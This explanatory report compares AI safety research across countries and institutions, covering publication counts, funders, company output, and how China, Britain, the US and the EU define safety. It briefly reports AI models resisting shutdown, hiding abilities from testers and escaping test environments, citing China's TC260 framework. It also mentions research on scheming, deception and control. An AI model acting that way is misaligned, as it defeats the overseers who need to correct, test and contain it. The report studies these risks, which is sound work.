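The institute can still do a lot without early access. It doesn't need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download, and it published its investigation of Mythos 5 in October, after both reported refusals. British universities depend less on early access, because most research on robustness, bias or explainability doesn't require an unreleased model. Losing early access would therefore reduce the institute's influence more than the number of British papers.

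### Is the United Kingdom unusual for its size?

The United Kingdom publishes about as much safety research per person as Canada and the United States, and far less than Singapore. The next table shows each country's papers per million people, based on approximate populations.

| Country | All safety articles, 2019–2024 | Highly cited safety articles, 2019–2024 | Responsible AI conference papers, 2025 |
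|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,471 ÷ 69 = 36 | 313 ÷ 69 = 4.5 | 103 ÷ 69 = 1.5 |
| Canada | 1,486 ÷ 41 = 36 | 209 ÷ 41 = 5.1 | 54 ÷ 41 = 1.3 |
| Singapore | – | 165 ÷ 6 = 27.5 | 112 ÷ 6 = 18.7 |
| Australia | 1,186 ÷ 27 = 44 | 230 ÷ 27 = 8.5 | 84 ÷ 27 = 3.1 |
| Germany | 2,588 ÷ 84 = 31 | 264 ÷ 84 = 3.1 | 68 ÷ 84 = 0.8 |
| United States | 11,829 ÷ 340 = 35 | 1,643 ÷ 340 = 4.8 | 394 ÷ 340 = 1.2 |

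Britain is ahead of Germany and behind Australia on all three measures. Its small lead over the United States at the conferences depends on the doubtful American figure for 2025.

Crediting all of Google's papers to Britain wouldn't make the country exceptional either. Adding the 363 articles would raise the British figure to 41 per million people, still below Australia's 44. For highly cited articles, adding Google's 119 would raise it to 6.3 per million, compared with Australia's 8.5.

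Singapore has six times as many highly cited articles per person as the United Kingdom, and more than twelve times as many conference papers. Full counting may exaggerate the gap, because Singapore's researchers often work with colleagues abroad. But if Singapore got half the credit for each of its highly cited articles and the United Kingdom kept full credit for its own, Singapore would still have three times as many per person.

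London, with about 9 million people, might be a fairer comparison for a city-state. To match Singapore's rate, London would need authors on about 248 highly cited articles, or 79% of the British total. That is a large share for one city, since Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh also do AI research. The Observatory doesn't publish counts by city, so London's actual figure is unknown.

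## Which institutions and funders stand behind the work?

Universities and public research institutes write most papers on AI safety, broadly defined. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most articles from 2019 to 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state network of more than 100 institutes. Google and Microsoft are the only companies in the top ten.

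| Organisation | Country | Articles | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as a percentage of its articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 126 | 20% | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 | 25% | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 | 17% | 50.9 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | 452 | 86 | 19% | 73.5 |
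| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 93 | 21% | 71.1 |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 87 | 21% | 84.4 |
| Google | United States | 363 | 119 | 33% | 199.5 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | – | – | 53.0 |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | – | – | 27.5 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 86 | 26% | 99.7 |

The dashes mark organisations outside the top ten for highly cited articles. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (75) and the University of Washington (73) are in that top ten instead.

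No organisation dominates the field. The ten in the table account for at most 8% of the world's safety articles, and the ten leaders in highly cited articles account for at most 18% of those articles. These are upper limits because an article with authors at two of the organisations counts twice.

China's output is somewhat more concentrated than America's. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to up to 16% of Chinese safety articles and 25% of the highly cited ones. The figures for the top two American organisations in each ranking are 9% and 15%. Part of the difference comes from treating the Academy's many institutes as one organisation.

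Tsinghua leads in highly cited articles, yet Carnegie Mellon's articles average many more citations. A few very famous papers explain most of this. Carnegie Mellon's 126 highly cited articles average 366 citations each, while Tsinghua's 145 average 163. Setting those articles aside gives an average for everything else:

Carnegie Mellon: (646 × 90.3 − 126 × 365.7) ÷ (646 − 126) = 24

Tsinghua: (588 × 56.5 − 145 × 162.9) ÷ (588 − 145) = 22

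The two universities' ordinary safety papers therefore attract about the same number of citations. Carnegie Mellon's best-known papers may also be older.

### Which companies publish the most?

Google and Microsoft lead by a wide margin, and six of the ten leading companies are American.

| Company | Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 363 | 199.5 |
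| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | United States | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 77.9 |
| Meta | United States | 124 | 70.5 |
| Robert Bosch | Germany | 93 | 59.6 |
| Nvidia | United States | 83 | 61.2 |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 63.1 |

The six American companies in the table have 1,331 articles between them, and the three Chinese companies have 363, the same number as Google alone. This 3.7 to 1 ratio is about twice the ratio between the two countries' overall totals, so large companies seem to contribute a larger share of American safety research than of Chinese safety research. Even so, the six American companies account for at most 11% of their country's articles.

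The table reflects the Observatory's broad definition of safety. Robert Bosch, an engineering company that supplies carmakers, probably ranks eighth because the definition includes work on making vision systems and other industrial AI reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most closely associated with research on severe risks, aren't in the table, so the Observatory must have found at most 76 safety articles from each.

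### What changes under a narrower definition?

A different set of organisations leads in the LessWrong classification, which covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers the risks of frontier models and misalignment. The other three cover truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and everything else. Much of what the Observatory counts as safety research would therefore fall outside the safety class.

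The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. Their share of accepted papers grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026:

| Year | Percentage about safety | Papers about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
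| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2025 share is close to the 6.4% that Silva found at ten conferences, which is some evidence that the two narrow definitions cover similar work. The boundary of the category is still unclear. A paper on why a model states falsehoods might belong under truthfulness or, if the model is deceiving its user, under safety.

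Interpretability is the largest subject in the safety class, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457) and adversarial robustness (298). Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and only nine are about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, though both subjects feature heavily in discussions of severe risk.

The classification's creators compiled a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, then searched for these names in each paper's opening pages and acknowledgements. A language model checked every match and chose the organisation that had presumably led the work. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, came first with 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had 46, and Google DeepMind had 42.

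The rules for choosing a lead organisation favour the top two, MATS and Mila. MATS gets credit for a paper even if its name appears only in the acknowledgements, whereas a company gets credit only if its own staff led the work. The language model also applied the rules more loosely to Mila and other organisations that aren't companies, so Mila's total includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind leads, and OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51) also pass MATS and Mila.

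### Does the list leave out Chinese groups?

The count probably leaves out much Chinese research. None of the organisations, programmes or funders named in the published results is Chinese. That is weak evidence, because the results include only the leaders, but Shanghai AI Lab is a better test. It co-authored about one in ten of China's frontier safety papers, which would be about 43 a year at the pace of June 2025. If a quarter of those reached the three conferences, the lab would add about ten papers a year. That would make it a sizeable contributor on a list that MATS leads with 48 papers over the whole period.

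Most of China's key research groups are at general universities such as Tsinghua, so a list of specialist safety organisations would miss them. It would miss many American professors for the same reason. The ranking is therefore a guide to which specialist organisations publish the most at these conferences, but a poor one for institutions in general.

The same limitation applies when using the classification to explain growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) had one. Papers with such links account for only about 15% of the increase. The rest presumably came in large part from ordinary university groups that had taken up the subject.

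Some of those groups must be Chinese, given how many Chinese authors publish at these conferences. The classification has no country data, so their share is unknown. The code and results are public, so anyone could add Chinese laboratories to the list and run the search again.

### How much do companies contribute?

Companies' measured share of safety research depends heavily on which papers are counted. The ten leading companies wrote at most 3% of the world's safety articles in the Observatory's broad count. Under the narrower definition, just three companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had authors on as many as 10% of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

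Strauss and colleagues found a higher figure when they compared five large AI companies with six American universities. They counted only research on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies had 383 papers on safety and reliability, and the universities had 795. Dividing credit among co-authors reduced these totals to 255 and 438, which gave the companies 37% of the combined total.

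That percentage applies only to the 11 institutions in the sample. Adding a dozen more universities would have lowered it, and most of the companies' smaller competitors would have added few papers to the corporate total. The study is more useful for comparing individual institutions. Google DeepMind published more safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities, although Carnegie Mellon is well ahead of Google in the Observatory's broader count.

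Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. Across all generative AI research, OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, while the universities' averages ranged from 17 to 30. Part of this advantage may have little to do with research quality, since people often cite a company's paper simply because they use its model.

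Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Universities produced 53 papers on misinformation, compared with eight from companies. A count that misses company papers will therefore miss more alignment research than bias research.

### What do paper counts leave out?

Much of the companies' safety work never becomes a paper. When a company releases a model, it may publish a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the remaining risks. A system card can contain more new evidence about an advanced model than most conference papers do. However, Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and databases of scholarly articles usually miss them. Researchers also publish results in company blog posts and on forums such as LessWrong.

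Whether a piece of research counts as a paper or a post depends partly on the company that publishes it. Delaney and colleagues used each company's own definition of a paper, so they included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", a series of short notes on interpretability that the company's website listed among its papers. Google DeepMind may reserve the word for more finished work, in which case similar notes from its researchers wouldn't count.

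Datasets can miss even famous papers. Strauss and colleagues found that their data lacked OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The data included only an earlier version, without those citations. Adding them would have raised OpenAI's total for all generative AI research in the dataset, which was 17,709 citations, by almost three-quarters.

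Other research stays inside companies. Strauss and colleagues saw some evidence that published generative AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They point to reporting that DeepMind may be withholding work for competitive reasons, and to its shift from pure research towards products. Their figures cover generative AI in general, so safety research may not have followed the same pattern. If it did, a country's paper count could fall even while its companies were doing more safety research.

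These omissions probably understate research output most for the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many specialist safety groups are based. They also understate output from the United Kingdom, where the AI Security Institute and part of Google DeepMind work. Leaving out system cards and company reports probably affects China's total less, because Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models. Leaving out Chinese-language articles affects it more. No one has measured the missing work by country, so this is an inference from where the organisations are and how they publish.

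The effect on the broad ranking is probably small. Strauss and colleagues counted 126 papers by OpenAI and Anthropic on all subjects, after dividing credit. Even if all of them were about safety and missing from the Observatory's data, adding them would raise the American total by about 1%. The same papers would matter much more in a count of frontier safety research, where the totals are far smaller, and more still in a comparison of citations.

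### Does funding explain the differences between countries?

It may explain some of them, but the available figures are too different to compare:

| Source of support | Figure | Is it specifically for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Credited in 120 conference papers | The papers are about safety, but the amounts are unknown |
| British government grants to two AI laboratories | Up to £60 million over six years | Only in part |
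| Nvidia's promise to British researchers | Computing worth $250 million over five years | Mostly |
| Chinese donations to scientific research | 14.6 billion yuan in 2023 | Unknown |

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is by far the most visible philanthropic funder in the three-conference classification. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, appears in the acknowledgements of ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute appears in eight. The search covered only the first part of each paper's acknowledgements, so the counts for all three funders are minimums.

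The 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy are about 5% of the total. Even if the search missed half of the papers Open Philanthropy supported, about nine in ten papers would have no credited link to it. Its money may still have had a large effect on particular subjects, or helped start the careers of people who later wrote papers funded by other grants. Acknowledgements can't show whether it did, or whether a paper would have existed without the grant. They also don't show how much of the money went to the United States, since a foundation can fund researchers abroad.

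Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that the British government announced up to £60 million in June 2026 for two laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. BOLD, led by Oxford, studies systems that keep learning and adapting. SOFAIR, led by University College London, works on open designs for AI systems. Both subjects are closer to general AI research than to safety, so counting the full £60 million as safety funding would overstate Britain's spending on safety.

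Nvidia, the American chipmaker, announced in October 2026 that it would support British safety research. The company will provide about $50 million of computing a year. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the supported research as work by leading academic laboratories on the safety of AI agents. Researchers are to use the computing to test agents and develop ways of reducing their risks, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026).

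Nvidia's support is access to processors, not money, a distinction that EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) also makes. Laboratories can't use it to pay salaries. The $250 million is a valuation, and its worth to British researchers will depend on the prices used to calculate it and on whether they have enough staff to use the capacity. When Nvidia made the announcement, it hadn't chosen the cloud companies that would supply the computing or said how much each laboratory would get. Some of the research will involve Nvidia's security products, so the company stands to gain from it.

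The Nvidia promise and the £60 million cannot explain Britain's place in the existing counts, because both date from 2026, while the Observatory's data end in 2024 and Stanford HAI's in 2025. If they lead to more British papers, the increase will appear in later editions.

For China, the main evidence is one writer's judgement. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers had "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. He argues that there is little philanthropy for this work and few established full-time jobs outside large institutions. Companies that sell safety services can earn money only from work that customers are willing to buy.

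Donation statistics can neither confirm nor refute this. *Giving China 2024*, a report by a Tsinghua institute and the data company Yishan Data, estimated that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Businesses gave about three-quarters of it. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or roughly $2 billion, but the report has no separate figure for AI safety. If safety received a thousandth of the research donations, for example, that would have been 14.6 million yuan.

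Foreign money is also harder to use in China. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office there or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, with the money passing through the partner's bank account. An American foundation can therefore support a small independent group in London much more easily than one in Beijing.

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly despite a shortage of money for independent groups. Most Chinese safety researchers don't rely on that money because universities and state-backed laboratories pay their salaries.

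The shortage probably has more effect on who does the research and how freely they choose their subjects. An independent group can spend a year testing whether companies' models deceive people, then publish results that embarrass the companies. University researchers might do the same, but they also have to consider their employer and the agencies that fund them. If China has few independent groups, it may produce less of this kind of work even as it publishes more papers overall. That is plausible, but no one has compared the subjects that independent and university researchers in China choose.

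Ordinary research budgets may matter more than dedicated safety funding for the broad national totals. Most of the leading organisations in the Observatory's ranking are large universities with many AI researchers, and a professor can start working on robustness or interpretability without a grant from a safety foundation. Testing this would require data on each country's annual spending on safety research, including salaries and computing at universities and companies. Without that data, the size of a country's AI research community and the share of it that works on safety are better documented explanations than funding.

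## Do countries mean the same thing by AI safety?

Countries don't mean quite the same thing by AI safety. Chinese, American, British and European officials all worry about people using AI to make weapons and about systems that escape human control. But they use different terms for these dangers and group them with different problems. They also disagree about how urgent the dangers are, as do people within each country.

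### What does *anquan* cover?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that the word can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of AI models, or the control of politically sensitive content. When the context doesn't make the meaning clear, some translators write "safety/security".

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) appears twice on the cover of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), an official guide to AI risks from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The English version translates it as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's full name.

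TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The risks in it range more widely than most English speakers would expect from the word "safety":

| Area | Examples in the framework | Usual English label |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Inventing facts, deceiving testers, refusing instructions | AI safety |
| Algorithms | Bias, poor explainability, weak robustness | AI safety or AI ethics |
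| Content | Attacks or bad training data that lead a model to produce illegal information | Content moderation |
| Data | Leaks of personal information, training data of unclear origin | Data protection |
| Supply chain | Foreign export controls that cut off chips and software | Trade or national security |
| Society | Disruption of social structures and ethical norms, loss of human control | Mixed |

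American officials defend their export controls on AI chips as a security measure, while TC260 lists such controls as a threat to *anquan*.

China's framework has covered social stability since its first version in 2024, which mentioned AI's effects on the "traditional social order". The second version, from 2025, warned of a large fall in demand for traditional labour, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

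China's binding rules have a narrower focus. Sheehan and Singer write that the main motive for them has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Early regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, but these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. A Chinese legal scholar explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory, though regulators may use it as a guide. It is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials and experts are thinking about than of what companies have to do.

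The same mixture appears in tests by CAICT, the government think tank that evaluates Chinese models. According to ChinAI, CAICT and the company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. Britain's AI Security Institute also studied a model's reasoning, but to learn why the model had attacked real people. Both studies count as *anquan* research, although they address very different concerns.

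Another CAICT report from 2025, co-written by people from the Ministry of Public Security, covers failures of "value alignment" as well as "information pollution". According to ChinAI, the report's figures on information pollution come from the news platform Jinri Toutiao, which had blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content.

### Is China more worried about loss of control than it was?

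Countries do mean the same thing by AI safety, at least in official documents and speeches. When Sheehan wrote in August 2024, the best evidence of Chinese concern about extreme risks came from scientists. Wen Gao, the director of a major laboratory and a government adviser, had co-written a 2021 paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. The paper argued that the result would be catastrophic without enough countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, began to speak about such risks more often in 2023.

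The political evidence was less clear. In a July 2024 document, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Sheehan points out that this call came in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while AI-generated content had its own section. That suggests the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. However, an official explanation of the document mentioned jobs and privacy but not the risks that Western researchers associate with frontier AI.

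Since then, the official language has become much more specific. The 2025 framework covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The 2026 version describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems. In it, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that its development might move beyond human control.

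Xi Jinping has also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, collected statements that show a willingness to cooperate, so readers can't tell from its memo how typical they are of Chinese policy.

In 2025 China also gained a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. The word "development" in its name reflects a wider priority. The 2026 framework puts promoting innovation first, and Sheehan quotes a Communist Party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat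 to security.

A risk can get more attention without becoming a high priority. In November 2025, CAICT published a report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood, and technological maturity. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, CAICT gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, because they are likely but not very severe. It gives medium-to-low priority to loss of control over human-level AI, which it considers extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

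CAICT therefore accepts that losing control would be a disaster, but questions how soon that could happen. Many Western scientists question this too. Despite the ranking, CAICT added "frontier safety" to its benchmark in February 2026, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI. Three months earlier, CAICT had observed that Chinese tests concentrated on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focused more on frontier risks.

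Standards have changed more slowly. China's first national standards on AI security, published in 2025, dealt with current harms, according to *AI Safety in China*. TC260's later report on AI agents mainly covers practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI does see some concern about loss of control in the report's proposed limits on agents' autonomy.

Chinese experts disagree about how urgent AI safety is. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have the legal power to suspend dangerous AI projects, but acknowledges that China's lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. In ChinaTalk's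 *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, one speaker says that the government has opened safety for discussion but hasn't decided its position. Policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

A country can share American worries about AI without accepting American proposals for addressing them. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that frontier AI be slowed worldwide, an analyst at the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that the analyst called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing.

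### Why did Britain and the United States drop the word "safety"?

The British and US governments both renamed their AI Safety Institutes in 2025 to signal a change in priorities. In February, the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that the new centre would support American innovation.

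The institutes' work has changed less than their new names suggest. CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities, and the British institute still studies alignment. The British institute gave up mainly the social side of safety. Its change of name would be hard to express in Chinese, because *anquan* is the ordinary word for both "safety" and "security".

Some researchers firmly distinguish the English words "safety" and "security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, even when conditions are uncertain and nobody is attacking the system, while security covers deliberate attacks. By that definition, a model that pursues the wrong goal on its own is a safety problem, and the AI Security Institute does a good deal of safety research.

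The term "safety" had critics before the renaming, for different reasons. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) argues that the term, as governments used it, seemed to prioritise visible harms and didn't require transparency. An AI system that made society less fair in ways that were hard to see could therefore pass as safe. Removing bias from the British institute's remit moved the institute further from what such critics wanted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected to that decision.

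Americans have never had a single definition of AI safety. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes it as research on unintended behaviour in machine-learning systems. The former US AI Safety Institute wrote of the risks of advanced AI, which is narrower because it leaves out simpler systems, but broader because it can include deliberate misuse. The government emphasises innovation, but not everyone in the industry shares that emphasis, and Amodei has proposed a slowdown.

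The European Union prefers the term "trustworthy AI". In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for it. One is "technical robustness and safety", and the others include privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight. Safety is therefore one part of trustworthiness, whereas China's framework includes bias and data leaks among *anquan* risks. The two lists cover many of the same concerns under different headings.

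The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses "trustworthy", but its rules for the most capable general-purpose models are closer to the British idea of frontier risk. The accompanying code of practice names loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons as risks. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy had pushed for self-regulation of these models instead, while the European Parliament wanted binding obligations.

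Researchers who worry about advanced AI often have more in common with foreign colleagues than with critics at home. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document on research priorities, lists a steering committee that includes Yao and Zhou Bowen from China and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley. Their agreement is weak evidence of their governments' views, because they took part as individuals and people who already care about the subject are the most likely to join such a committee.

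### Should AI safety cover every harm from AI?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, as well as bioterrorism and AI that escapes control.

They point out that many researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. One influential paper, by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, defines the field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Another describes the safety problem as a threat to humanity's survival. People who define the field this way tend to treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

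Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be most useful, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a concept that explains what the field's central projects have in common and helps reduce harm.

Supporters of a broad concept of AI safety argue that the same methods often serve research on both social and catastrophic harms. A safety test can check whether a language model will produce hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Studying a model's internal workings might reveal deception or discrimination that isn't always visible in its answers. Supporters also argue that people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between efforts. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and both groups to have a voice in policy.

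Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves out work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve lives. They reject the idea that safety research must use engineering methods, because that requirement would exclude philosophy and proposals for regulation. The Emerging Technology Observatory is closer to the engineering view, since it leaves out most policy research.

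There is also a serious case for centring the field on catastrophe. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, fears that AI systems much more intelligent than people could pursue goals that conflict with ours and leave humanity unable to control its future. That loss might be irreversible. Methods that correct a biased chatbot may also fail on a system that understands its testers and hides its intentions. On this view, a separate field keeps people working on problems nobody has yet had to solve in practice.

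Critics reply that attention to speculative disasters takes money and talent away from people AI is harming now. Others complain that these critics' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

The two kinds of research share methods, which is a good reason to treat them as related. But a broad definition doesn't settle which should take priority. Judging projects on their merits still requires weighing a possible catastrophe against smaller harms that are already happening, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how to do that.

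### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together much less often than they would if they chose co-authors regardless of field. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

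In total, 2,874 papers matched only safety keywords ("pure safety") and 2,959 matched only ethics keywords ("pure ethics"). Only 609 papers, or 9.5% of the total, matched both ("mixed").

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the communities lowers both of their rates but counts only once in the total. The figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined one of each. If researchers had chosen partners regardless of field, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one community.

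However, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out collaborations with these authors or assigns each of them to one side. If it leaves those collaborations out, the 83.1% describes only the more specialised researchers and overstates how divided the field as a whole is.

The study's other results are less striking. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities (the abstract gives this figure for papers, but the detailed results are for authors). When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors, as in many research networks, and little from the divide. The distance between researchers is better evidence of separation. Within five steps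 of co-authorship, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community were connected, compared with an expected 21.5%.

The study covers conference papers but not journals or preprints, and people can read each other's work without writing papers together. It also doesn't compare countries, so it can't show whether the divide is wider in the United States than in China.

### How do definitions affect the rankings?

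Each count applies one definition to every country. China's official use of *anquan* therefore doesn't change what the Emerging Technology Observatory counts as safety, but it may affect the subjects Chinese researchers choose and the words they use in their abstracts. The choice of definition can raise one country's count more than another's, because countries specialise in different subjects.

| Subject | Observatory's safety research | AI Index's responsible AI | TC260's framework | Catastrophic risks only |
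|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Content moderation | Partly | If it matches a keyword | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | If it matches a keyword | Yes | Yes |

Concordia AI selects papers mainly by the model they study, so work on several of these subjects can qualify if it concerns an advanced model.

**Adversarial robustness** is the only one of the four subjects with a useful country comparison. China publishes more of this work than the United States, so counting more of it as safety raises China's share. Classifying deliberate attacks as security rather than safety, as Lin, Sun and Shroff do, would probably lower it. If a third of each country's adversarial articles now have the safety label, removing them would leave the United States with about 9,800 safety articles and China with about 3,800,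 raising the ratio from 1.7 to 2.6. The real fraction is unknown and may differ between the countries.

Neither the AI Index's country totals nor the Observatory's safety totals separate fairness from other topics, so it is unclear which country would gain if both left it out. But China would very likely still rank first in the 2025 conference count without fairness papers. It led by 418 papers, and only 462 papers were about fairness and bias. China would lose its lead only if nearly all of those were Chinese papers that had no American co-authors and didn't also belong to another responsible AI topic.

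The Observatory probably counts research on stopping a model from producing harmful text, but not research on using AI to moderate people's posts, since that doesn't make the AI system itself safer. Counting both might raise China's total, because Chinese regulators care a lot about content. This is a guess based on policy, as neither the Observatory nor the AI Index gives country totals for content moderation research.

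The available counts can't show which country leads research on loss of control. Concordia AI's count covers only China, and the LessWrong classification doesn't sort papers by country. It also includes so few papers on deception and control that one productive research group could change the order of countries.
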